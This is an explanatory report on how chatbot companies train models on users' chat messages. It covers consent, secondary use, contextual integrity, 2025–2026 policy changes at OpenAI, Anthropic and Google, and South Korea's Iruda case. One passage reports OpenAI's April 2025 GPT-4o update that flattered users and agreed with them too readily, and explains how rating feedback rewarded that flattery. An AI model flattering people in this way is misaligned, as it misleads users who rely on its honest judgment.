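# Training conversational AI on users' chat messages: consent, secondary use and AI characters in advertising

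## How chat messages become training data, and what consent and purpose mean

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn how to continue a piece of writing from enormous amounts of text. Much of that text comes from the public internet, but some comes from users. Companies store what people write to a chatbot, and many train later models on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT on users' chats unless they have opted out.

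Authorities in Europe, South Korea and the United States have ruled on several cases about training conversational AI on users' chat messages. These cases repeatedly raise the questions of what users agreed to and whether the later use stayed within that agreement. A related dispute is whether the owner of an AI character (the stable name, manner and personality a chatbot presents) needs separate permission to show it in advertising if private conversations helped shape it.

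### From message to model

Suppose a user types this into a chatbot: "I miscarried on Tuesday, at eleven weeks. My sister Ruth drove me to St Anne's, and Colm hasn't told his parents yet. Please help me write to my manager, Mrs Adeyemi, without giving the reason." The message is invented, but the large companies describe most of the steps that follow.

The company first stores the message. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default period of eighteen months, which the user can shorten to three, lengthen to thirty-six or make indefinite. Even if the user has switched saving off, Google keeps the message for 72 hours, partly because the system needs the earlier lines of a chat to answer the next one. An account setting then largely decides whether the message may be used for training, and at the biggest services that setting is often on by default. Even if a ChatGPT user has opted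 out, clicking thumbs-up on the draft email may allow the entire conversation to be used for training, including the mention of the miscarriage. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may also use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models that its safeguards team works with.

The next step is de-identification, the removal or masking of details that point to a person. Anthropic cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data; OpenAI tries to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". Software does this fairly well for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, and less well for the rest. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them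 in return for free chatbot access. Its curators had already run one removal tool over the data. A second tool still flagged personal details in more than 70% of the sampled queries, though some of the names belonged to fictional people. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that such tools do not look for. In the invented message, a good filter would delete Ruth, Colm, St Anne's and Mrs Adeyemi but leave the miscarriage at eleven weeks.

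Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. It disconnects the chats from users' accounts before outside contractors see them. This protects users, but it also means that deleting their chat history doesn't delete the reviewed copies, which are no longer linked to their accounts and are kept for up to three years.

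Engineers also have to choose which chats to train on, since most would improve a model little. They can remove duplicates and spam and keep exchanges in which a reply went noticeably well or badly. Companies say little publicly about this step. Training comes next, and it can use a message in quite different ways.

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the predictions are almost random, and each round of practice adjusts the parameters to improve them slightly. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to example replies. Engineers pair the user's message with a good answer, perhaps the one a reviewer wrote, and the software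 adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. For a message *x* and a reply made up of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it raises the sum log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … over the whole reply. The user's words usually serve only as the message being replied to, but a model can also be trained to produce them. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained on the users' side of a large body of conversations, so that they learn to write as users do. A model trained this way on the sentence about the miscarriage would be learning to imitate that sentence.

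Preference training uses comparisons between answers, so nobody has to write an ideal one. For example, a rater might see two draft emails and pick the kinder one. In the common version, a second model is trained to give each reply a score *r*, assuming that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to favour replies that score well. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that such methods commonly reduce feedback to a single aggregate measure, so one grieving user's reaction is averaged with everybody else's.

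Users also give feedback without rating anything, through corrections such as "Too cold, and don't mention the hospital." A company can learn from these remarks, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for learning directly from them and from a user's long-term history. But *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) found that the signal almost disappears when the follow-up is unrelated, as when someone who asked for an email next asks for 27 times 4. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Chats are evidently useful to developers, but these findings don't show that every stored chat is useful.

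Finally, the company releases a new model, and replies change slightly for everyone. The user could not find her message in the model. Opting out at this point does not remove it either, because OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations.

Older chatbots, and some recent ones, work by retrieval: they search a database of sentences that people once wrote and send the best match unchanged. A user who mentions a bad week might then receive another person's sentence, such as "I miscarried on Tuesday, at eleven weeks". OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that their models hold no such store of text. This describes the mechanism correctly, but a trained model can still sometimes reproduce passages of its training data, an effect called memorisation.

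### Four uses of one message

Training on chats changes the model that all users share. Personalisation uses a person's past messages to shape the replies to that person, without changing the model. For example, a chatbot might use what a woman told it a month earlier to ask how she is feeling, or to avoid a painful subject such as babies. Google personalises replies through a separate feature called Memory, and warns that Memory may draw on sensitive information from earlier chats. A user can reasonably agree to personalisation and refuse training, or the reverse.

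A third use is targeting advertisements. The company uses the message to decide which advertisement the user sees, perhaps one for grief counselling. Google states that it does not currently use Gemini chats to show advertisements and will say so if that changes. OpenAI promises that it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. This is a narrower promise, because a company can match advertisements to conversations itself without sharing the text. Ordinary website tools can also send conversation text to other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared 20 chatbots and found that Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service, while their privacy policies named other recipients but not Clarity.

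The last use is quoting a chat in public, where strangers read the user's actual words. This requires no training. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 researchers discovered Google's search engine was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently made shareable. The conversations included passport numbers and medical records. A promise about any one of these four uses does not cover the other three.

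### Consent, purpose and secondary use

Consent is a free, specific and informed agreement that a person can refuse and later withdraw. A company would have a user's consent if, after the email was written, it asked her whether it could train on the conversation, explained what that involves, served her just as well if she declined and let her change her mind. It does not have her consent merely because she never objected, since she cannot give informed agreement if she doesn't know she has a choice. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 chatbot users, nearly all of them on ChatGPT, and found that most did not know they could opt out of training.

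Under opt-in, the company uses nothing until the user agrees. OpenAI, for example, trains on its business customers' data only if they explicitly ask to share it. A pop-up with the training switch already set to "on" is not opt-in, even if it is labelled that way. Under opt-out, which applies to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, the company uses everything until the user objects. Google offers no opt-out from the processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, because its settings do not stop that use. Both systems can apply to a single conversation. If the user had spoken her message aloud to Gemini, Google could by default use the transcript for training but not the recording.

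Google's legal grounds in Europe follow a similar division. It relies on consent for Memory and audio, and on legitimate interest for improving models with chats. Under European law, legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data without consent if the user's interests do not outweigh the company's.

Under purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. A service keeps to this rule if it holds the miscarriage message for three days to answer follow-up questions and then deletes it. It breaks the rule if it collects the message to draft an email and then sells an insurer a list of women with recent pregnancy losses. Many uses fall between these two cases, and whether they are allowed depends largely on how broadly the company described its purposes at the start. Google's notice, for example, includes the broad purpose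 "develop new services".

Secondary use is any use beyond the purpose for which the person gave the data. Training on the chat is secondary use, whereas reading its first line to write the fourth is part of producing the email the user asked for. Another example of secondary use involves ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations. Zhang and colleagues note that its users may not have expected their chats to be displayed publicly, yet a dataset of some 50,000 of them became popular for fine-tuning other models. The original request cannot justify a secondary use, but the use is not necessarily wrong. The person may have consented to it, or it may be compatible with the first purpose.

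### Contextual integrity

A secondary use might be wrong even when the company has leaked nothing, but explaining why requires a theory of privacy that goes beyond secrecy. Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed one in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which holds that the norms of the setting in which people share information govern where it may go next. In an example from Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a physician may pass a patient's symptoms to a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

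Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Judging a flow requires specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which it moves, such as in confidence, by sale or as the law requires. Changing any one of these may make an appropriate flow inappropriate, even if the information was already known. For example, people in the street can see each other, but a camera lets someone watch them without being seen. Ruth and the hospital both know about the miscarriage, but Ruth would do wrong by telling Mrs Adeyemi, even if Mrs Adeyemi had already guessed.

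On this view, consent is only one of many transmission principles. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix a system built on notice and consent, because it relies on people being able to understand all the relevant facts when they agree. She wants substantive norms for each setting instead.

The five-part scheme lacks a parameter for use, which matters when companies train on chats. If the company that received a message also trains on it, with no outside reviewer, the sender, recipient, subject and type stay the same, but the use changes. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add use as a parameter, and that she is "increasingly persuaded". The addition seems nearly indispensable for chatbots.

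Deciding which setting a chatbot belongs to is harder. Participants quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would tell no other person, but the confidentiality rules that bind clinicians do not apply to chatbots. If the setting is health care, training on the miscarriage message seriously breaches its norms. People may expect such use, however, if they see a chatbot as something like a search engine. Nissenbaum accepts that some new practices have no earlier counterpart. For these, she would weigh the interests affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the setting. The last consideration is a strong one in medicine, because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away.

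Survey evidence only partly fits the theory. Tran and colleagues showed each of 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios in which a user's chats went to an outside organisation, varying the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect on how appropriate participants found the sharing, even when the purpose was personalising advertising rather than improving the user's experience. Ratings fell by about four points on a 100-point scale when the user was not informed. They did not differ detectably between users who were asked for consent and users who were only told, so the experiment arguably measured the effect of notice more than consent. But the average rating was only 37.6, and people who dislike all outside sharing have little room to rate some purposes lower than others. When the same survey asked directly about uses of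 chat history, willingness averaged 62.9 for more personalised replies, 46.9 for product recommendations and 26.6 for making the user's social media posts more popular. Purpose does seem to matter to people, at least when they consider the uses one at a time.

### People who never used the service

The invented message mentions five people besides the user: Ruth, Colm, Colm's two parents and Mrs Adeyemi. They may never have used a chatbot themselves. Zhang and colleagues read 200 shared ChatGPT conversations, a sample weighted towards those with personal details, and found that users commonly disclosed other people's data when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user had pasted in correspondence about poor living conditions that included a staff member's name, email address and phone number.

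Assistants that connect to a mailbox or calendar widen the problem because they can bring in years of messages that other people wrote. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around a single user and call this "information-mediated involvement". It made up only 8 of the 123 instances of other people's involvement that they catalogued, but that probably reflects what researchers have studied more than how often it happens.

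Google asks users to get permission before recording others in a live chat and to upload only content they have the rights to. Here, that duty falls on a woman writing to her employer three days after a miscarriage, who is unlikely to think of it. Even if her own consent is well informed, she cannot consent for Colm. He has no account with the company, so he has no training setting to switch off, and he will not know there is anything to object to unless she tells him.

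## Claude's 2025 terms and default training at the large chatbot companies

Until the autumn of 2025, the default training setting depended on the chatbot. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT messages unless the user objected, while Anthropic trained on Claude messages only if the user explicitly agreed. Anthropic announced the end of that policy in August 2025. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes the company as the last holdout among the major providers.

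### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* applied to the individual Free, Pro and Max plans, and to Claude Code, its programming assistant, when people used it from one of those accounts. It exempted Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. The same person could therefore come under different rules when using Claude at work and at home.

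New users choose a training setting when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up about the new terms, with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller type below it, a training switch already set to "on". They could put off the decision until 28 September 2025, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude.

Critics objected that people in a hurry would press the large button and agree to training without noticing the switch. Anthropic presented the window as giving users a choice, and users could turn training off without losing access to Claude. The fairness of the design depends largely on how many people saw the switch, which outsiders cannot measure. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. That seems right, although a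 window that everybody must answer gives users more notice than a setting they have to find.

Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses training and for five years if the user allows it. The new terms cover only new or resumed chats. Anthropic does not use deleted conversations for future training. Even if a user opts out, it may still use feedback the user submits, which it keeps for five years, and chats flagged for safety review.

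Anthropic said it made the change mainly because real conversations would help it detect scams and abuse more accurately, with fewer false alarms about harmless chats, and would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning.

### What six companies disclose

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, is the fullest comparison of company policies from this period. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find documents shown only inside the product. In total they collected 28 documents, at least six of them from OpenAI.

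The researchers read the documents without using a language model and labelled passages with a coding scheme. They based most of the scheme on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires companies to tell Californians what they collect and why. They took some categories from European law and added others for practices that neither law describes, such as using chats as training data. A second team member reviewed each person's labelling. This method can establish what companies disclose, but not what they do with the chats.

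King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training. They relied instead on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company might keep users' interactions to improve its AI models, yet they marked Amazon as "Not Specified" in their summary table. They also treat Google inconsistently, reporting no clear way to opt out in the text but listing one in the table. The companies' vague wording probably explains some of these inconsistencies. Ordinary users are unlikely to find the practices easier to classify than researchers who had 28 documents to work from.

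Some companies train on more than chats. Microsoft listed data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with its advertisements. Meta included posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages. Microsoft excluded the contents of files uploaded to its Copilot chatbot, whereas Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might train on uploaded files.

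All six companies appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had the loosest limits; Meta, for instance, promised only that it would keep information for as long as it needed it. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people may read chats to improve models.

The companies differed most in how they treated children. Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not verify ages. Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats if they were signed in. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI let teenagers open accounts but did not say whether they trained on teenagers' chats. King and colleagues reasonably infer from this silence that the three companies probably did. OpenAI has since added a control that lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's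 account.

Business customers generally had a protection against training on their messages that consumers lacked, a difference King and colleagues call a two-tiered system. This shows that companies can run a chatbot service without training on every customer's messages, at least when the customers they exclude pay and can negotiate.

Privacy policies from a single month in 2025 go out of date quickly. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 providers in five countries. Software matched each sentence with the most similar sentence in the previous version, and two researchers then sorted the differences by subject. The team found 3,463 edits, most of them additions. OpenAI published 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about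 one every two and a half months.

The policies were about 54% longer than baseline policies for older kinds of software, and they required college-level reading. Product launches and regulators' actions drove most of the changes, though regulators' actions often affected the policies only after a delay. Some companies replaced the names of particular laws with broader phrases, which makes it harder for users to know their rights. A person who read OpenAI's policy only in 2023 would have missed many later revisions.

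### The settings in 2026

*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September 2026 that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training by default. The services differ more in how users can refuse and what they lose by refusing.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, in a version from 4 November 2026, describes a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which controls whether a user's chats are used for training. It is on by default for personal accounts, and turning it off does not affect chat history. Archiving a chat, or locking it to hide it from the normal list, does not keep it out of training. Temporary chats are not used for training, although OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and the setting applies to it.

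The switch has exceptions besides the one for rated conversations. The Daybreak programme gives approved users more access for sensitive work such as cybersecurity. OpenAI may train on Daybreak sessions even when the switch is off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Codex, the company's programming assistant, has a separate setting for the surrounding files and other context in which it works, and turning off training in ChatGPT does not change it.

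Users give up more by refusing training at Google. Christakis, who compared the policies and interfaces of five chatbots, found that turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting generally stops it from saving chats. Someone who wants to return to a long conversation about a medical problem therefore has a reason to leave the setting on, even if she objects to training. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also used to put chat history and training under one switch before separating them. That change suggests that Google combines the two by choice rather than out of technical necessity.

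The table gives the date of the latest evidence for each service. The entries for Copilot and Meta AI are the oldest, so they are the most likely to be out of date.

| Chatbot | Default on personal accounts | How to refuse | Exceptions and costs | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Switch in Data controls, or request in privacy portal | Rated chats, Daybreak sessions; separate setting for Codex environments | OpenAI, 4 November 2026 |
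| Gemini | On | Turn off "Keep Activity" | New chats generally not saved | Christakis, 2026 |
| Claude | On unless the user turns it off | Switch in Privacy Settings | Safety-flagged chats, submitted feedback | Anthropic and Wheeler, August 2025; default confirmed by Christakis, 2026 |
| Grok | On | Opt-out available | Data may pass to connected services | Christakis, 2026 |
| Copilot | On | Opt-out available | Data from other Microsoft products may also be used | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
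| Meta AI | On | No clear route found | Posts and photos may also be used | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

### Reports that ChatGPT's switch turned itself back on

In September 2026 several ChatGPT users complained that the setting allowing training on their chats had come back on after they turned it off. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on an anonymously run site critical of AI, describes their discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. One person said they had noted when they turned training off and later found it on again. Another said they had turned it off only the week before, and a third found it back on after resubscribing and updating the app. Other users, several of them in the European Union, said the setting had stayed off for months or years.

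A separate complaint from the developer Edoardo Contente spread at the same time. OpenAI offers two ways to opt out, a switch in the app and a request form in its privacy portal, and Contente argued that using only one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that either method was sufficient, which OpenAI's documentation supports. In that reply, he did not address the reports that one of the opt-outs had reversed itself. An OpenAI employee who joined the forum discussion said that the company took great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports either.

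These reports don't establish that OpenAI deliberately changed anyone's setting. They come from people who chose to post, and some may have misremembered what they did. The changes could also have innocent technical causes. For example, OpenAI saves a signed-out user's choice only in that person's browser, so someone who checked the setting in a different browser might find training on. That would not explain a setting that changed after a new subscription, which sounds more like a software fault. OpenAI could investigate by comparing the complaints with its records of account settings.

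Even an accidental reset would matter, because opting out covers only new conversations. If a user had opted out but the switch came back on in June and they didn't notice until September, OpenAI could treat three months of their chats as available for training. If either opt-out method is sufficient, as Sottiaux says, a request through the privacy portal should still protect a user whose switch has changed.

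### Whether the default amounts to consent

Default training meets some of the conditions for consent better than others.

Most of the large services let users refuse and keep using the chatbot, which is an important part of free choice. The drawbacks of refusing are minor with ChatGPT and Claude, greater with Gemini and unclear with Meta AI. The wording of a setting can also put some pressure on users to agree. King and colleagues criticise "Improve the model for everyone" because it makes refusal seem selfish and omits the company's own interest. The phrase may well be true, but a neutral label such as "Train on my chats" would make the decision clearer.

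Users can rarely choose which chats are used for training, because one setting usually covers everything from a recipe or a piece of code to a message about a miscarriage. A ChatGPT user can open a temporary chat for a sensitive subject, but has to think of it before starting. The training setting also does not control other uses of chats, such as advertising. Christakis reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. Personalised advertising has separate controls, is on by default and draws on past chats if the memory feature is active.

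Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and wellbeing conversations. The company would not train on them, use them for advertising or add them to its general memory of the user. It would also delete them quickly and strictly limit which employees could read them. The user could still return to earlier conversations, which a temporary chat does not allow. This would solve much of the problem for people who know they are about to discuss their health. But the woman in the example might not choose it, because she thinks of her request as an email to her manager. Companies would need to offer the mode when health came up, or make its protections the default for all chats.

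The most serious doubt is whether users are informed, as the interviews by Zhang and colleagues already suggested. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 conversational AI users in which 7%, or about 15 people, had opted out of training. Even if the sample had been random, the true proportion could plausibly lie between about 4% and 11%. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

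A low opt-out rate doesn't prove that the remaining users object to training. Some may know about the setting and be happy to contribute, but a company cannot distinguish them from people who have never heard of it, since both groups leave the switch alone. King and colleagues rely here on general research showing that people rarely change defaults. A more direct test would randomly assign new users to a switch that starts on, a switch that starts off or a question with no preset answer, and then compare their choices. Anthropic has operated under both opt-in and opt-out, so it could publish the share of users who allowed training under each. The comparison would be imperfect, because existing users also had to respond to a pop-up, but it would be much more informative than the opt-out rate alone.

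Public disclosures give few details about training on users' chats. A California law requires developers to summarise their training data, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This confirms that users are a source, but it groups private conversations with exercises written by paid trainers, so readers cannot tell how much of the data comes from each.

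Users can change the setting at any time, and Claude users can also keep an old chat out of later training by deleting it, but neither step alters a model that has already learned from the chat. Deletion also has limits. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, a file in a ChatGPT project remains until the user deletes the project itself. OpenAI also retained some user data from April to September 2025 during its legal dispute with *The New York Times*. The company restricts that data to meeting legal obligations, not training, but a user who pressed "delete" might reasonably have expected it to be gone.

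By this standard, a person who read Anthropic's pop-up, understood it and left the switch on consented, but someone who opened a ChatGPT account and never learned about the setting did not. Companies may have another legal basis for using that person's chats, but they should not say that the person agreed.

### What companies gain from chats, and what can go wrong

Companies have substantial reasons to train on chats. Engineers can write test questions, but they cannot anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask or every way an answer will disappoint them. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. Other training material is also scarce. King and colleagues note that developers admit they have already collected as much English text from the web as they can, which makes conversations with their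 own customers more valuable. OpenAI says that chats make its models more accurate, more capable and safer, but it gives no figures.

Published experiments provide some support. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers at Meta and their collaborators tested two ways of learning from conversations. In the first, a model uses the user's next message to rewrite a poor reply, then learns to prefer the new version. If the user complained that a draft email was "too cold", the rewrite would be warmer. In the second, a scoring model judges possible replies based on the same user's earlier conversations. Models trained with either method followed instructions and tailored replies to individuals better than the comparison models did. Liu and colleagues' mixed results suggest that the benefit depends on the task.

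The Meta experiment used conversations from WildChat, whose contributors had agreed to share them. Its results therefore support learning from chats but don't show that companies need to take them by default. Volunteers may be too few or too unusual to represent all of a company's users, especially those who speak less common languages. A company could test this by training one model on volunteers' chats and another on an equally large sample from all users.

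User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised people extravagantly and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days, after widespread complaints and mockery (MacRumors, *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update*, 2025). OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped make the model more flattering.

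A small bias in ratings is enough to produce this effect. If people prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one 55% of the time, the formula commonly used in preference training scores the flattering answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. The advantage is slight in one conversation, but training can reward it wherever the same choice arises, and the resulting model may flatter nearly everyone, including the 45% who preferred the plain answer. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the bias more precise but would not correct it.

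This matters for consent because companies claim particularly broad rights over feedback. Christakis found that at least two providers let a single feedback click override a user's refusal of training without any warning. Yet a click is a poor guide to whether an answer was good for the user. Companies could record the rating without keeping the conversation, or ask permission when the user clicks. The first option would lose useful context, since a rating means little without the answer it refers to. Asking permission would only interrupt the user briefly.

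It remains very difficult to establish whether a particular chat improved a model. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth external force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. Popular AI (2026) reported in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been putting unpublished drafts on closely related questions into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it trained on those sessions and at first received no answer. He says he has no evidence that OpenAI trained on them.

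In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication and pointed out that the proofs differed significantly. The company considered it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but said it could not rule this out. The denial is compatible with that possibility, because training on a user's draft can make a model slightly better at the kind of mathematics the draft contains without anyone looking it up.

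The mathematician Andreas Thom had raised a similar concern about an earlier OpenAI result in his field, group theory. The result drew heavily on his research with Gábor Kun, and he and his colleagues had discussed their work with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced it. When he asked whether his chats could have contributed to the result, an OpenAI researcher replied that they had not. According to Notebookcheck, Thom believes the reply addressed only direct access to his chats, not training. He had turned training off on 29 June, but that did not cover his earlier chats.

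There is no public evidence that Thom's chats contributed to the result, and mathematicians often arrive at similar methods independently. His complaint still shows a limit of de-identification. He argues that removing a person's name does not remove the mathematical idea, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026). Deleting the names removes at least part of the danger for the woman writing to her manager, but a mathematician with an unpublished proof has little reason to hide his name. He wants to protect the idea, which a model can still learn from.

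## Iruda: private messages between couples turned into a chatbot character

The South Korean chatbot Iruda, also written Lee Luda, answered its users with sentences that other people had written in private. This made the use of their messages much clearer than in the case of the mathematician Andreas Thom, who could not show that his chats had influenced a product. Iruda's developer, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab, had collected the messages through two apps that analysed people's relationships. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, penalised the company, the first time it had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

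### From a relationship test to a chatbot

Scatter Lab's app Science of Love gave dating advice based on users' conversations with a partner, which they uploaded from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. According to *South Korean tech company pays mind boggling fine*, a blog post by the consultancy Tsaaro, an insecure user could pay the equivalent of US$4.50 to find out how much a partner really loved them. Judging a partner's affection requires reading what the partner wrote, so the uploads included messages from people who had not uploaded anything. Scatter Lab's other app, Text At, also analysed the emotions in people's messages.

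Between February 2020 and January 2021, Scatter Lab used these logs to develop and run Iruda. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the Commission's investigation found the company had trained on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users. That is an average of more than 15,000 sentences per user.

Scatter Lab presented Iruda as a 20-year-old female student and launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* reports that teenagers made up 85% of users in early January.

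### How a stranger received someone else's sentence

Scatter Lab used the messages to train a model on 9.4 billion sentences and to build a reply database of about 100 million sentences, all from women in their twenties. When somebody wrote to Iruda, the software selected a sentence from this database and sent it as the reply.

Suppose a teenager told Iruda that he couldn't sleep and got the reply "Me neither, I keep thinking about what your mum said." A woman could have sent that sentence to her boyfriend two years earlier, but the teenager would have thought the software had made it up.

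Most of the stored sentences, such as "Have you eaten?", probably revealed little about who wrote them. But Iruda repeated people's words constantly. Choi reports that it had held 70 million conversations by early January. Even if each contained only one reply, Iruda would have used each sentence in the database 0.7 times on average. It would have used some many times and others never, but a woman whose messages were in the database had a realistic chance of having her words sent to a stranger.

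This repetition was part of the design, unlike memorisation in a generative model. Retrieval has one privacy advantage over training. If a woman objects to a sentence, engineers can find it in the database and delete it, so the chatbot can no longer send that copy.

### XiaoIce's reuse of its own conversations

Microsoft had already built a chatbot that reused conversations on a larger scale. It launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion for people to form long-term emotional bonds with. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. By May 2018, Microsoft had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and responses from XiaoIce's chats with users. It had also gathered pairs written by people on social networks, forums and news sites.

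For each new message, XiaoIce's software searched the database for up to 400 possible replies. A neural network trained on the same pairs generated up to 20 more, and a ranking system chose among the candidates. A stored conversation could therefore both supply a reply directly and help train the network that generated new ones.

The 70% figure may count stored responses that XiaoIce itself had sent along with lines that users wrote, so fewer than 70% of replies may have been another user's words. Iruda's database is easier to interpret because it consisted of sentences that real women had sent to people they knew.

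XiaoIce's designers also took more care with the text. They removed pairs containing personally identifying information, though such filters can miss an intimate story without names, and kept only responses that suited the character. XiaoIce's maker at least reused messages within the service they were written for, whereas Scatter Lab used messages that couples had written to each other.

Users' conversations shaped XiaoIce's character as well as its replies. The designers studied the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person's persona "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" users were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl. This inference is strange, because young women's good manners do not show that other users want to talk to a young woman. But XiaoIce's character drew only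 on a general pattern across millions of people, whereas Iruda used sentences that individual women had written.

### What users saw, and what Scatter Lab posted on GitHub

In January 2021, users of Science of Love began to complain that their KakaoTalk conversations had leaked. Choi writes that real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders had reportedly appeared. Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, adds that phone numbers and addresses came up in conversations with Iruda. These reports came from users and do not establish how often personal information appeared.

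Scatter Lab apologised for not telling users specifically that it would use their data for new services, but said it had de-identified all the training data. The Commission later found that the company had taken no steps to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the conversations before training on them. This makes the users' reports more believable, although the finding was about the training data, and the details users saw would have come from the reply database.

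The company had also exposed some messages on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. From October 2019 to January 2021 it shared AI models there together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. The sentences included 22 names without surnames and 34 places, as well as people's gender and whether the two people in a chat were friends or lovers.

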